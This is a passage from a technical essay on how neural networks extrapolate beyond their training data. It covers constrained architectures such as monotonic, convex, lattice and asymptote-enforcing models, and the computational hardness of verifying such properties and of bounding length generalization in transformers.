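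The fixed kernel is a further simplification, because real networks change their internal features as they learn. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) tracks the kernel throughout training. In this account, extrapolation fails when a new input depends on combinations of weights that the training examples did little to adjust. A network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well and the others poorly. Accuracy was higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions were more similar as measured by the kernel. This correlation comes from a small test, with ten images per digit, and does not provide a limit on the error.

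*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, the predictions of large networks with many inputs often drift toward a constant, which the straight-line theorems would not suggest. The constant is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average training output. This happened on eight datasets, with both image networks and transformers.

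Several features of these networks may explain the difference. Many contain normalization layers, and classifiers usually convert their outputs to probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Ziomek and colleagues add that in high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the datasets that force unlimited growth are unlikely to occur. The straight-line results apply best to networks that have no normalization layers and predict a number from a few inputs. Other networks may return an ordinary-looking average for an input unlike their training data, and users are less likely to notice that error than an enormous prediction.

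## Models built to obey a constraint everywhere

The activation function and the training algorithm determine how an ordinary network extrapolates, even if no one chose them for that purpose. A modeler who knows something about the true function can instead build the model so that every prediction is consistent with that knowledge. The proofs that such models obey the constraint are usually short and hold at any distance from the data, but they do not guarantee that the predictions are accurate.

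Suppose exact measurements give f(8) = 6 and f(10) = 7, and there are no data beyond 10. If f never decreases, f(12) is at least 7, but it could be 8 or 8,000. If f is also concave, which means that its slope never increases, then its slope beyond 10 is at most the slope between the last two points, which is 0.5. Over two more units, f can therefore rise by at most 1, so

7 ≤ f(12) ≤ 8

The range widens with distance, and at x = 20 it runs from 7 to 12. Measurement errors also widen it, so if each measurement could be off by 0.1, the range at x = 12 becomes 6.9 to 8.3. For a convex function, whose slope never decreases, the last slope gives a lower limit instead, so f(12) is at least 8 and has no upper limit.

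Shape constraints like these rarely determine a unique continuation, but combining them can confine it to a useful range if the true function has the assumed shape.

### Non-negative weights

The simplest way to build a network whose output never decreases as an input rises is to allow only non-negative weights and use an activation function that never decreases. Raising an input then can't lower any unit in the first layer, so it can't lower any unit in the next layer, and so on up to the output. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers as usual, and the network uses their absolute values or squares as its weights. If the output should fall as some input rises, the modeler reverses the sign of that input.

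The difficulty is choosing the activation function. ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights or applying ReLU to them always gives another convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights therefore cannot level off after rising, as a drug's effect does when it rises quickly at low doses and then flattens. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units can level off, but they must eventually do so even if the true function keeps rising. They are also harder to train, because these activation functions are almost flat except near zero.

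Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, solve this by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, z), which rises until it reaches 0 and then stays there. Applying one after the other gives

max(0, 1 + min(0, αx − 0.5))

For positive α, this function is 0 up to x = −0.5/α, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5/α, and stays at 1. When α is large, it is almost a step, and a network with enough layers can combine such steps into any function that never decreases. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers with alternating activations are enough to match any such function, with any number of inputs, at any finite set of points.

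They also show that ordinary ReLU works if every weight is zero or negative. Each layer then reverses the direction of the input's effect, so with four layers of weights the output never decreases as the input increases. The step above, for example, equals max(0, 1 − max(0, 0.5 − αx)).

These networks can fit almost any monotonic data, so their design restricts extrapolation little more than monotonicity alone does. A network that passes through (10, 7) could return 7 or 8,000 at x = 12. Unlike a bounded network, it can follow a rising trend past the data, but whether it rises at the right rate depends on training.

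### Convex networks

Convexity is a drawback when the true function levels off, but some functions are known to be convex, and Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced input-convex networks for them in 2017. Their activation functions are convex and never decrease, and their weights are non-negative after the first layer. The first-layer weights can have either sign because a straight line is convex whichever way it slopes.

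The small ReLU network from earlier that matches x² at −1, 0, 1 and 2 is of this kind. The line through (1, 1) and (2, 4) reaches 28 at x = 10, so any convex function through the four points must be at least 28 there. The network returns exactly 28, which satisfies the constraint but is far below the true value of 100.

### Tables of values

A used car should not gain value from being driven further, but a model trained on a few noisy sales might predict that it does. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) give this example in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* and propose a model, called a lattice, that is easy to check for monotonicity. The model stores output values at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them.

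With two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest lattice stores one value for each corner of a square. Write θ₁₀ for the value where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and name the others in the same way. The slope of the interpolated function in the direction of x₁ is

(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁)

This is a weighted average of two differences between neighboring corners. If both differences are at least 0, the slope is never negative. If one is negative, the slope is negative along the edge joining those two corners. So these two differences are enough to tell whether the function ever decreases in x₁. For example, if θ₀₀ = 0, θ₀₁ = 0.4, θ₁₀ = 1 and θ₁₁ = 0.4, the function never decreases in x₁. But when x₁ = 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.4.

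With D inputs, the lattice has 2ᴰ corners, and a guarantee for every input requires D × 2^(D−1) comparisons.

| Inputs | Stored values | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

Each comparison is a simple inequality, and training can enforce all of them. But the number of stored values doubles with each added input, which Gupta and colleagues identify as the practical limit. Their case studies used up to 16 inputs.

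A lattice covers only a fixed range of each input. If its grid extends past the training data, monotonicity still holds out to the edge of the grid, but the stored values past the data depend mostly on the constraints and on how strongly training favors smooth functions. The lattice has no values to interpolate beyond the grid. A modeler could treat any larger input as lying at the edge, which would keep the function monotonic but make it constant from there on.

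### A limit on the slope

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in each input always lies between −λ and λ, where the modeler chooses λ. They then add a straight line with slope λ for each input that should have a non-decreasing effect:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of those inputs)

The slope of f in each of these inputs is between 0 and 2λ, so f never decreases as any of them increases. The LHCb experiment at CERN adopted a network of this kind to select which particle collisions to record.

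The software keeps the slopes of g within the limit by rescaling the weights during training. In a network with m layers of weights, each layer can magnify a change in its inputs by a factor of at most λ^(1/m), so all the layers together magnify it by at most λ. With two layers and λ = 0.25, for example, each layer can pass on at most half of a change. The ReLU activation function has a slope of 0 for negative inputs, so it blocks changes that the limit would allow, and a ReLU network under this kind of limit cannot fit |x| when λ = 1. Kitouni and colleagues therefore use an activation function that sorts the values within small groups of units, which rearranges the values without shrinking them.

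This design restricts the continuation more than monotonicity alone does. With λ = 0.25, the slope of f is between 0 and 0.5, so a model that passes through (10, 7) must return a value between 7 and 8 at x = 12. Concavity gave the same range earlier, but here the modeler has to know the largest possible slope in advance. If λ is too small, the model can't follow the true function, and if λ is too large, the upper limit is of little use.

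In one test, the networks learned log(x) from data whose noise grew with x. Beyond the data, ordinary networks mostly followed the last one or two noisy points, and some of their predictions fell. The constrained networks' predictions never decreased, even when the last few points sloped downward.

### Correcting outputs that break a rule

Some constraints apply to the output itself rather than its slope. For example, a robot's steering command might have to stay within limits that depend on the robot's position. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a final layer, HardNet, that corrects any output outside the allowed set. The layer is present during training, so the rest of the network adapts to the correction.

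A single linear rule has the form a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs and a·y is a weighted sum of them. Both a and b can depend on the input. The layer replaces the network's output y with

y − (a/‖a‖²) max(0, a·y − b)

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. If y obeys the rule, the second term is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise, y moves to the nearest point that does obey it. For example, suppose the first output must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, an output of (3, 5) breaks this rule, and the formula moves it to (4, 4).

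With several linear rules, a similar formula moves the output to the boundary of each rule it breaks without changing its distance from the boundaries of the others. The formula works only if some output satisfies all the rules, no rule is a combination of others, and there are no more rules than output variables. The corrected output is not always the nearest allowed one, so the earlier proof that projection onto a convex set never increases the error does not apply. For curved convex sets there is generally no formula, and the computer has to solve a small optimization problem for every prediction.

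Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with rules that excluded certain outputs at various inputs from −2 to 2. They tested them at 401 points across the whole range. HardNet's average squared error was 0.16, and it broke no rules. The error was 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty for breaking the rules. Both broke rules at about half the points.

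HardNet did well here because the rules gave it accurate information about the function in places where it had no training data. The penalty applied only at the training inputs, so it had little influence far from them. Applying the penalty at other inputs as well might have narrowed the gap.

### Known behavior at the extremes

For some functions, theory gives the values far from the data but not those in the middle. One example is the value of a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a set date. Suppose the fixed price is 10 and interest rates are zero. If the share price S is far below 10, the holder will probably never use the option, so it is worth almost nothing. If S is far above 10, the holder will almost certainly buy the share, so the option is worth about S − 10. The option's value therefore approaches 0 as S falls and the line S − 10 as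 S rises. These limiting lines are called asymptotes.

Banks must value complicated contracts, which can require slow simulations. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate these calculations quickly, but stress tests, which estimate losses in a market crash, routinely use inputs outside the training range. Antonov explains in *How can our knowledge of asymptotics translate into control* that training on a wider range isn't a satisfactory solution because nobody knows in advance how wide the range must be, covering it takes many more examples, and fitting the extremes can make the network less accurate under ordinary conditions.

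Routray and Hientzsch (2025), in *Enforcing Asymptotic Behavior with DNNs for Approximation and Regression in Finance*, build the asymptotes into the model with the formula

f(x) = a(x) + z(x) × N(x)

Here N is an ordinary network. The function a follows the known lines outside an interval from L to U and joins them smoothly inside it. The function z is 0 outside the interval and proportional to (x − L)²(x − U)² inside. The network can therefore adjust predictions only inside the interval. Since z and its slope are both 0 at L and U, the model has no jumps or corners there.

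One example in the paper uses the option above with one year left, a volatility of 10%, L = 7 and U = 13. Volatility measures how much the share price typically fluctuates. The standard Black–Scholes formula values the option at about 0.00004 when the share price is 7, and at about 0.0015 above the line x − 10 when the share price is 13. With the exact asymptotes, a(x) is 0 up to 7, (x − 7)²/12 between 7 and 13, and x − 10 afterwards. At a share price of 10, a is 0.75 but the correct value is 0.40. With the paper's scaling, z is 0.89 there, so training has to bring N to about −0.39. At a share price of 100, the model returns 90 whatever the network outputs.

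If the Black–Scholes assumptions hold, this guarantees accuracy as well as form, because the option's value keeps getting closer to the asymptotes. In the paper's tests, a network with built-in asymptotes trained faster and fitted the data more closely than an ordinary network. It did better with separately estimated asymptotes than with ones learned during training. But the training prices ran from 0 to 20, well past both 7 and 13, so these tests measured how well the models fitted the data, not how well they extrapolated.

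The formula is a simpler version of a method that handles several inputs at once, which Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg presented in *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control* (2020). They begin with a spline, a smooth function made of polynomial pieces, that has the correct asymptotes. A network then learns the difference between the spline and the true function. Its final layer adds up bell-shaped curves so that their total is effectively zero beyond a chosen distance. They demonstrated the method on SABR, a popular model in which volatility itself varies randomly. According to Piterbarg, quoted in *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, they chose SABR because its true values can be calculated exactly for any inputs.

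There is less evidence that banks use the method. According to the same article, the financial software company Numerix planned to add it to its production library but had not yet done so. Piterbarg suggested using it for the adjustments banks make to prices to cover risks such as a trading partner's default, and Antonov suggested using it for complex options that require simulations with a lot of computation. Research has continued along similar lines, including *A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula* (2026), which keeps an existing formula for SABR and trains a network to correct its errors.

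A less demanding approach is to choose an activation function that makes the network extrapolate linearly and to learn the slope from data. Huge and Savine (2020), in *Differential Machine Learning*, prefer this because it works for contracts whose asymptotes nobody has calculated. Since ordinary simulations produce few extreme cases, they suggest simulating more of them. They acknowledge that this worsens the fit in the middle, which was also one of Antonov's objections to training on a wider range.

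### Hard constraints compared with penalties

Building a property into a model takes effort, and for many properties nobody knows how to do it, so most modelers use a penalty. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) explains why penalties tend to leave small violations. A penalty on negative slopes is 0 wherever the model's slope is positive, so it doesn't affect training there. The next few adjustments only improve the fit to the data and can push the slope below 0 again. The penalty then corrects it, and the cycle repeats. A separate test with no data to fit supports this explanation, because the penalty method satisfied every constraint after about 2,000 training steps and the network then stopped changing.

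Wiedemann and colleagues instead use a second network, s, which they call a neural slack variable and whose output is always positive. Training penalizes the squared difference between s(x) and the main model's slope at x. The second network adapts to the slopes that the data suggest, but it can't match negative ones. Because it rarely matches the slopes exactly, the penalty keeps influencing them even when there are no violations.

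They compared the methods on 100 noisy measurements of a function that mostly rises between −1 and 1. The soft methods checked the slope at 200 points during training, and the team then looked for violations at 10,000 points. The comparison also included Lagrangian methods, which automatically adjust the penalty weight at each point. The table summarizes 100 runs of each method with different random numbers.

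| Method | Runs with no violation found | Average share of points in violation | Average error on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 24% | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.6% | 0.092 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2.0% | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.5% | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 100 | 0% | 0.096 |
| Built-in monotonicity | 100 | 0% | 0.085 |

The penalty method removed most of the problem, but rarely all of it. The steepest downward slope averaged 0.0003 with the penalty, compared with 1.2 for the unconstrained network. That would be good enough for many purposes, but only the network with built-in monotonicity comes with a proof, and proving that a network not built this way is monotonic can take an impractical amount of computation. All the tests were within the training range, so they do not measure violations beyond it.

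When the experiment used a more flexible main network and a fixed set of check points, the penalty fell to 0 but violations remained between the points. This problem gets worse with more inputs. Wiedemann and colleagues trained networks to fit convex functions of two to five inputs, using 10,000 new check points at every training step. That is equivalent to a grid with 100 points per side for two inputs, but only about six per side for five. They then tested each network at 10 million points, with five runs for each number of inputs.

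| Inputs | Penalty | Neural slack variable | Input-convex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Violations in every run | No violations found | Always convex |
| 3 | Violations in every run, about 10 times as large | Violations in some runs | Always convex |
| 4 and 5 | Violations in every run | Violations in every run | Always convex |

With four or five inputs, the worst violations under the penalty method were three to five times as large as those with neural slack variables. The input-convex network avoided this problem because its convexity doesn't depend on check points, but it fitted the data less closely than the other two methods.

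A small violation can be serious in finance. An implied volatility surface summarizes the market prices of options with different strike prices and expiry dates. If its slopes and curvature break certain inequalities, the prices it implies allow arbitrage, or riskless profit. Banks also use the surface to calculate local volatility, which is undefined wherever one of the inequalities fails. On 251 daily surfaces for Nasdaq-100 options, the penalty method left violations at about 0.06% of the points checked, while the method with neural slack variables left none that the team could find. The slack-variable method also had the lowest error of the three methods tested.

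That result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Each surface depends on a list of 32 numbers as well as on the expiry date and the option's fixed price, so the constraint has to hold over a 34-dimensional space, which no practical number of check points can cover densely. The method can also be sensitive to the design of the second network. In the test without data, one type of network worked only with 8, 16 or 32 units per layer, and another failed at every size. Wiedemann and colleagues recommend building the constraint into the model wherever possible.

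### Do hard constraints make models less accurate?

A common objection to hard constraints is that they reduce the range of functions the model can represent and can make training harder. The input-convex networks above are one example. HardNet is another. In a test where a simulated vehicle had to steer around two obstacles, HardNet never broke the safety rules, but its routes' total on the training objective, where lower is better, was about 8% higher than with a penalty. The penalty method achieved its lower total partly by breaking the rules, so the gap reflects the effect of obeying them more than a weakness in HardNet.

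Comparisons of fit can also be misleading. In the 100-run experiment, the unconstrained network had a lower error than the one with built-in monotonicity, but the table gives errors on noisy training data, so part of the difference may come from fitting the noise. A fairer comparison is between two networks that both satisfied the constraint. The slack-variable method with the more flexible main network had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.081 for built-in monotonicity. This suggests that some monotonic architectures can reduce accuracy somewhat, even when the data are roughly monotonic.

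Mathematicians have answered the objection with proofs, called universal approximation theorems, that a type of network can come as close as desired to any function in some large class. Sartor and colleagues prove this for functions that never decrease. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet can approximate any function that obeys the rules, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region and the rules vary continuously with the input. For a single rule, this works because an ordinary network can come as close as desired to the true function, and moving its output to the nearest allowed value never takes it further from a true value that is also allowed.

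These theorems show that a good constrained model exists, but not that training will find it. Suppose an output must be at most 1, the network produces 3, and the correct value is 0.5. HardNet changes the 3 to 1, but it would also change 2.9 to 1, so a small adjustment to the network doesn't change the error, and gradient descent gets no signal from that example. Min and Azizan say this rarely causes trouble in practice, because other examples usually move the weights, and they suggest training briefly with a penalty before adding the final layer.

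The theorems also apply only within a bounded region and only to true functions that satisfy the constraint. Gupta and colleagues found that on problems where monotonicity was a reasonable assumption, lattices could match the accuracy of random forests, which average many decision trees. They suspect that simpler, more interpretable models lose accuracy mainly when the assumed structure fits the true function poorly.

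### When the imposed property is false

If the true function falls by an amount Δ between two inputs, any model that never decreases must be wrong by at least Δ/2 at one of them. For example, if the true value falls from 5 to 4, such a model does best by predicting 4.5 at both inputs. More data and better training cannot reduce this minimum error. In their 100-run experiment, Wiedemann and colleagues deliberately used a true function that falls slightly near the middle, so every run without violations was wrong somewhere on that stretch.

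Inside the training support, a modeler can sometimes notice this by comparing the model with an unconstrained one on new data from the same range. If the constrained model fits clearly worse, the assumption may be false. Outside the support, the modeler has no data for this comparison. Suppose f is the response to a drug, measured up to a dose of 10, where the response is 7. If the drug becomes toxic at higher doses and the response at 12 is only 3, every monotonic model that fits the last measurement is wrong by at least 4 at that dose. The upper limit of 8 still holds, because a concave function can rise and then fall.

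Concavity is the assumption that fails for the metal spring. It would limit the extension at 15 newtons to the 30 millimeters that Hooke's law predicts, but a spring stretched past its elastic range can extend further.

Requiring a model to obey a true property can still cause problems if the inputs always change together, as force and temperature did in the warming room. Kitouni and colleagues warn that if x₂ always equals −x₁ in the training data, requiring monotonicity in both inputs makes the problem ill-posed and produces unwanted results.

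Assuming the wrong asymptote can be expensive. Huge and Savine note that straight-line asymptotes are a common assumption in finance, but they warn that the industry lost billions in 2008 on contracts, such as variance swaps, whose values did not follow straight lines at the extremes. A variance swap's payoff depends on the square of volatility. A straight line that matches the square and its slope at a volatility of 30 gives 3,900 at a volatility of 80, where the square is 6,400.

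## Proofs that a guarantee cannot be checked or computed

Non-negative weights make a network monotonic by design, but most networks are trained without that restriction. Someone who wants to rely on one of these networks beyond its data might check whether it is monotonic anyway. For the line ax + b, the sign of a gives the answer. For large polynomials and ReLU networks, there is strong evidence that every method that always answers correctly takes impractically long in some cases. A related problem for models that read text is that there may be no way to calculate how long their training examples must be before they handle longer ones correctly.

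### Hard problems and undecidable ones

In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The input to the 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ choices. Good algorithms can often skip most of them, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

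A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for 3SAT and thousands of other problems. The usual proof is a reduction, which quickly translates any 3SAT formula into a case of the new problem. The matching term for properties that must hold at every input, such as monotonicity, is co-NP-hard. Two inputs can prove that a network is not monotonic, but there may be no short proof that it is monotonic.

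A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, always stops with the right answer. Unlike the difficulty of NP-hard problems, this doesn't depend on an unproven belief about fast algorithms. Both terms are about solving every case of a problem, so particular cases can still be easy.

### Convexity of polynomials

A polynomial of degree two is convex if a single matrix of its coefficients passes a standard test, which is fast even with many variables. Polynomials of odd degree three or higher are never convex. N. Z. Shor's question about degree four appeared on a list of open problems in 1992. *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2010) showed that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is convex is NP-hard, even if all its coefficients are small.

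The polynomial x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ is convex, but x⁴ + 10x²y² + y⁴ is not. The second one equals 12 at (1, 1) and only 10.75 at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so it has a hump between those two points. To prove that the first has no hump anywhere, one has to show that its second derivative is never negative at any point (x, y) in any direction (u, v). That derivative is

(12x² + 2y²)u² + 8xyuv + (2x² + 12y²)v²

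The middle term can be negative, but the whole expression equals

4(xu + yv)² + 8(xu)² + 8(yv)² + 2(yu)² + 2(xv)²

A sum of squares is never negative, so the polynomial is convex. Computers can search for such a sum efficiently with semidefinite programming, and any sum they find is a proof that anyone can check.

If the search finds no way to write the second derivative as a sum of squares, the polynomial may still be convex. Ahmadi and Parrilo had already found a convex polynomial that the search misses for this reason. The hardness proof gives a reason to expect such gaps, since a fast test that had none would also solve 3SAT. The search also takes more computation as the number of variables grows. With 100 variables and only fourth-degree terms, it has to combine 10,000 products like xu and yv.

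The reduction starts from a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether an expression that is quadratic in each of two groups of variables is ever negative. Ahmadi and colleagues add fourth-degree terms large enough that the total is convex exactly when the original expression is never negative. Convexity is still decidable, but the algorithms that always give the right answer take time that grows at least exponentially with the number of variables, so in practice they handle only a few variables.

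### Monotonicity of neural networks

The three-unit network that matched x² at four points has slopes of −1, 1 and 3 on its three straight pieces, so it is not monotonic. Checking every slope is easy for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of n units, because it has at most n + 1 pieces. With many inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it is co-NP-hard and every violation has a short proof. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explicitly constructs networks that are hard instances from 3SAT formulas.

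The construction has one input for each variable of the formula. Its first layer turns each input into two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the variable and one for its negation, and at most one of them is above 0. For each clause, the network adds the numbers for its three literals and caps the total at 1. If every input is 0 or 1, the sum of these capped totals over all m clauses is the number of true clauses. Subtracting m − 1 and applying ReLU then gives a value g(z) that is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to the nearer of the two never lowers g(z).

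The last step adds one more input, t, which runs from 0 to 1:

f(z, t) = max(0, g(z) − t)

If no choice makes every clause true, g is 0 everywhere, so f is 0 everywhere and never decreases. If some choice makes every clause true, f falls from 1 to 0 at that choice as t rises from 0 to 1. So the network is monotonic in t exactly when the formula has no solution.

A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network of only 1,203 units. If the formula has exactly one solution, the network violates monotonicity only where the inputs round to that solution. Each test of inputs chosen at random between 0 and 1 would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of finding the violation. A long search that found no violation would therefore be little evidence that the network is monotonic.

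In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that it is hard to decide whether a ReLU network maps every input in one given region to an output in another. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this remains co-NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output, even when the question is only whether the output ever exceeds a fixed number.

Other changes to the problem make it harder. Checking monotonicity for networks with sigmoid units is at least as hard as proving that certain systems of polynomial equations have no real solution. Wurm suggests that this is why monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks or are not guaranteed to find an answer. When weights are uncertain, for example because of faulty memory, deciding whether some combination of weights within narrow ranges leads to a forbidden output is as hard as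 solving such systems, even for networks with no nonlinear units.

### Tools that check networks

Verification software attempts these checks anyway. One exact method, from *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), visits every straight piece of a network within a chosen region and checks the signs of the slopes. If the signs all agree, the network is monotonic in that region, and if not, the method shows where monotonicity fails. The same approach checked three safety properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units.

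Other tools translate the network into logical or arithmetic constraints and use a general-purpose solver to search for a violation. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) calculates that a straightforward translation needs more than 800 yes-or-no variables for a network with only three hidden layers of 20 units. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses a solver to find pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, but notes that checking a network does not make it monotonic.

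Computing interval bounds takes much less computation. The method starts with the lowest and highest possible value of each input and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. For a unit's lower limit, it multiplies positive weights by the lower limits of the incoming values and negative weights by the upper limits. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

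The result can be too loose to be useful. Consider the network

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

For x between −1 and 1, the network's output is always between 0 and 1. But the first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the interval method bounds the output only between −1 and 2. It can't certify that the output is never negative, because it allows any combination of values from the two units' ranges.

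Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem here. For inputs between −1 and 0, the second unit is always 0, and the output's lower limit is 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the lower limit is again 0. Many modern verifiers split a region whenever its bounds are inconclusive. But halving the range of each of 20 inputs just once gives about a million regions.

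*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) uses interval bounds during training to guarantee that the finished network obeys given rules for every input within fixed limits. Gradient descent adjusts the earlier layers, and interval bounds then give the range of values that can reach the last layer. A solver chooses last-layer weights that obey the rules for every value in that range, including combinations that no real input produces. Goyal and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest training values of each feature as the limits. The guarantee then covers unfamiliar combinations of features but ends when any single feature leaves its training range. Wider limits would extend the guarantee but loosen the interval bounds.

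Verifiers usually check a bounded region of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from one photograph. An exact method could in principle cover an unbounded region, because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces. But a certificate for a bounded region guarantees nothing about inputs outside it, however large the verified network is.

### How much worst-case hardness matters in practice

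The hardness proofs use networks built to encode 3SAT formulas, and networks trained on ordinary data may be much easier to check. Solvers for 3SAT often succeed on large formulas from engineering, even though no known algorithm is fast on every formula. The proofs therefore don't show how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network.

Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian about exact verification of ReLU networks after small random noise is added to every weight and offset. Under a standard assumption similar to the belief that 3SAT has no fast algorithm, no verifier that always answers correctly has a fast average running time on all such networks. This is some evidence that the difficulty doesn't depend only on finely tuned weights. But a few extremely slow cases can dominate an average, so the result doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

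Building a property into a model avoids the general check, and Wurm describes this as a sensible response to how hard that check is. For a network with an increasing activation function, a computer only has to confirm that each weight is non-negative, so ten million weights need ten million comparisons. A lattice also has a complete list of comparisons to check, but the list grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

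The weight check is sufficient but not necessary, like interval bounds and sums of squares. The two-unit network above is 0 up to −1, rises to 1 at 0 and stays there, so it never decreases. It would still fail the check because it has a negative weight. A modeler who uses only networks that pass gives up some monotonic networks in exchange for a quick proof, though the universal approximation theorems for monotonic architectures limit how much this restricts the functions that can be approximated in principle.

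### How long the training examples must be

Text, computer code and sums can be any length, but a training set only contains inputs up to some maximum length N. *Length generalization* means that a model trained on these short inputs also answers correctly on longer ones. This is extrapolation, with the strings of up to N symbols as the training support.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies an idealized version of the problem. A function labels every string of 0s and 1s with either 0 or 1. The learner receives every string of up to N symbols with its correct label and has unlimited computing time. It picks the simplest function that fits all the labels, for example the one with the shortest description.

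Suppose the true function has complexity at most c. Only finitely many functions are this simple, and any two of them differ on some string. For each pair, take the length of the shortest such string, and let N(c) be the largest of these lengths. Training data that cover every string up to length N(c) leave only one possible function, so the continuation is identifiable. If the data stop earlier, at least two of these functions agree on all the training data but differ on a longer string.

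The number N(c) always exists, so a learner that receives longer and longer strings eventually settles on the right function. But the learner can't confirm that it has done so unless it can calculate N(c) or some higher number. Chen and colleagues prove that this calculation is possible exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function.

The proof first shows that a computable length bound N(c) gives a test of equality. To compare two descriptions of complexity at most c, we compute N(c) and try both descriptions on every string up to that length. If they agree on all of these strings, they agree everywhere. Conversely, a test of equality lets us compute N(c). We list every pair of descriptions with complexity at most c, use the test to discard the pairs that define the same function, and search for the shortest string that separates each remaining pair.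 Every search ends because the two functions differ, and the length of the longest string found is N(c).

Finite automata are an easy case. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For example, two states are enough to track whether the number of 1s so far is even. For automata with at most c states, training strings of length 2c − 2 are sufficient. This is because two such automata have at most 2c states between them, which can be sorted into two groups by the answer they give immediately. If looking one symbol further ahead doesn't split any group, looking further never will. Since there can be at most 2c groups, the splitting stops after at most 2c − 2 symbols.

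For 20 states, strings of up to 38 symbols are sufficient, but there are about 550 billion of them, and the ideal learner receives them all.

For context-free grammars, by contrast, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the grammar. These grammars are rules for building strings with nested parts, such as matching brackets, and programmers use them to define computer languages. It is undecidable whether two such grammars produce the same strings, so any formula for the training length will be too low for some grammar, even if the learner has perfect data and unlimited time.

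### Length bounds for transformers

To apply this theory to language models, researchers use C-RASP, a formal language that closely matches what certain transformers can compute. A C-RASP program counts how many symbols so far meet some condition and compares the counts. The simplest programs that Chen and colleagues study accept a string if

a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program accepts strings in which more than half of the symbols are 1s. For programs of this type, a training length proportional to T² is enough. For a restricted type of two-layer program, which counts the results of K earlier comparisons, the sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K.

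Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. Their proof makes programs check multiplication. For example, the string

xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

contains three x's, two y's and six z's, and so represents 3 × 2 = 6. To check strings of this kind, a program requires the number of z's minus the number of Z's to equal the number of x's at every y, and the number of z's to equal the number of Z's at every Y. A few more comparisons enforce the order of the symbols.

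Additions and constants are easier to represent, so a C-RASP program can check any system of equations built from these operations. The program accepts at least one string exactly when the equations have a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Matiyasevich proved undecidable in 1970. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, or whether two programs are equivalent.

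This doesn't contradict the earlier two-layer bound, because the programs that bound covers can't use fixed limits such as "the number of a's exceeds the number of b's by at most 4". *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) also gives bounds for one- and two-layer transformers. According to Yang and colleagues, the model in that paper rules out sudden jumps in some of its functions, and transformers appear to need such jumps to run C-RASP programs.

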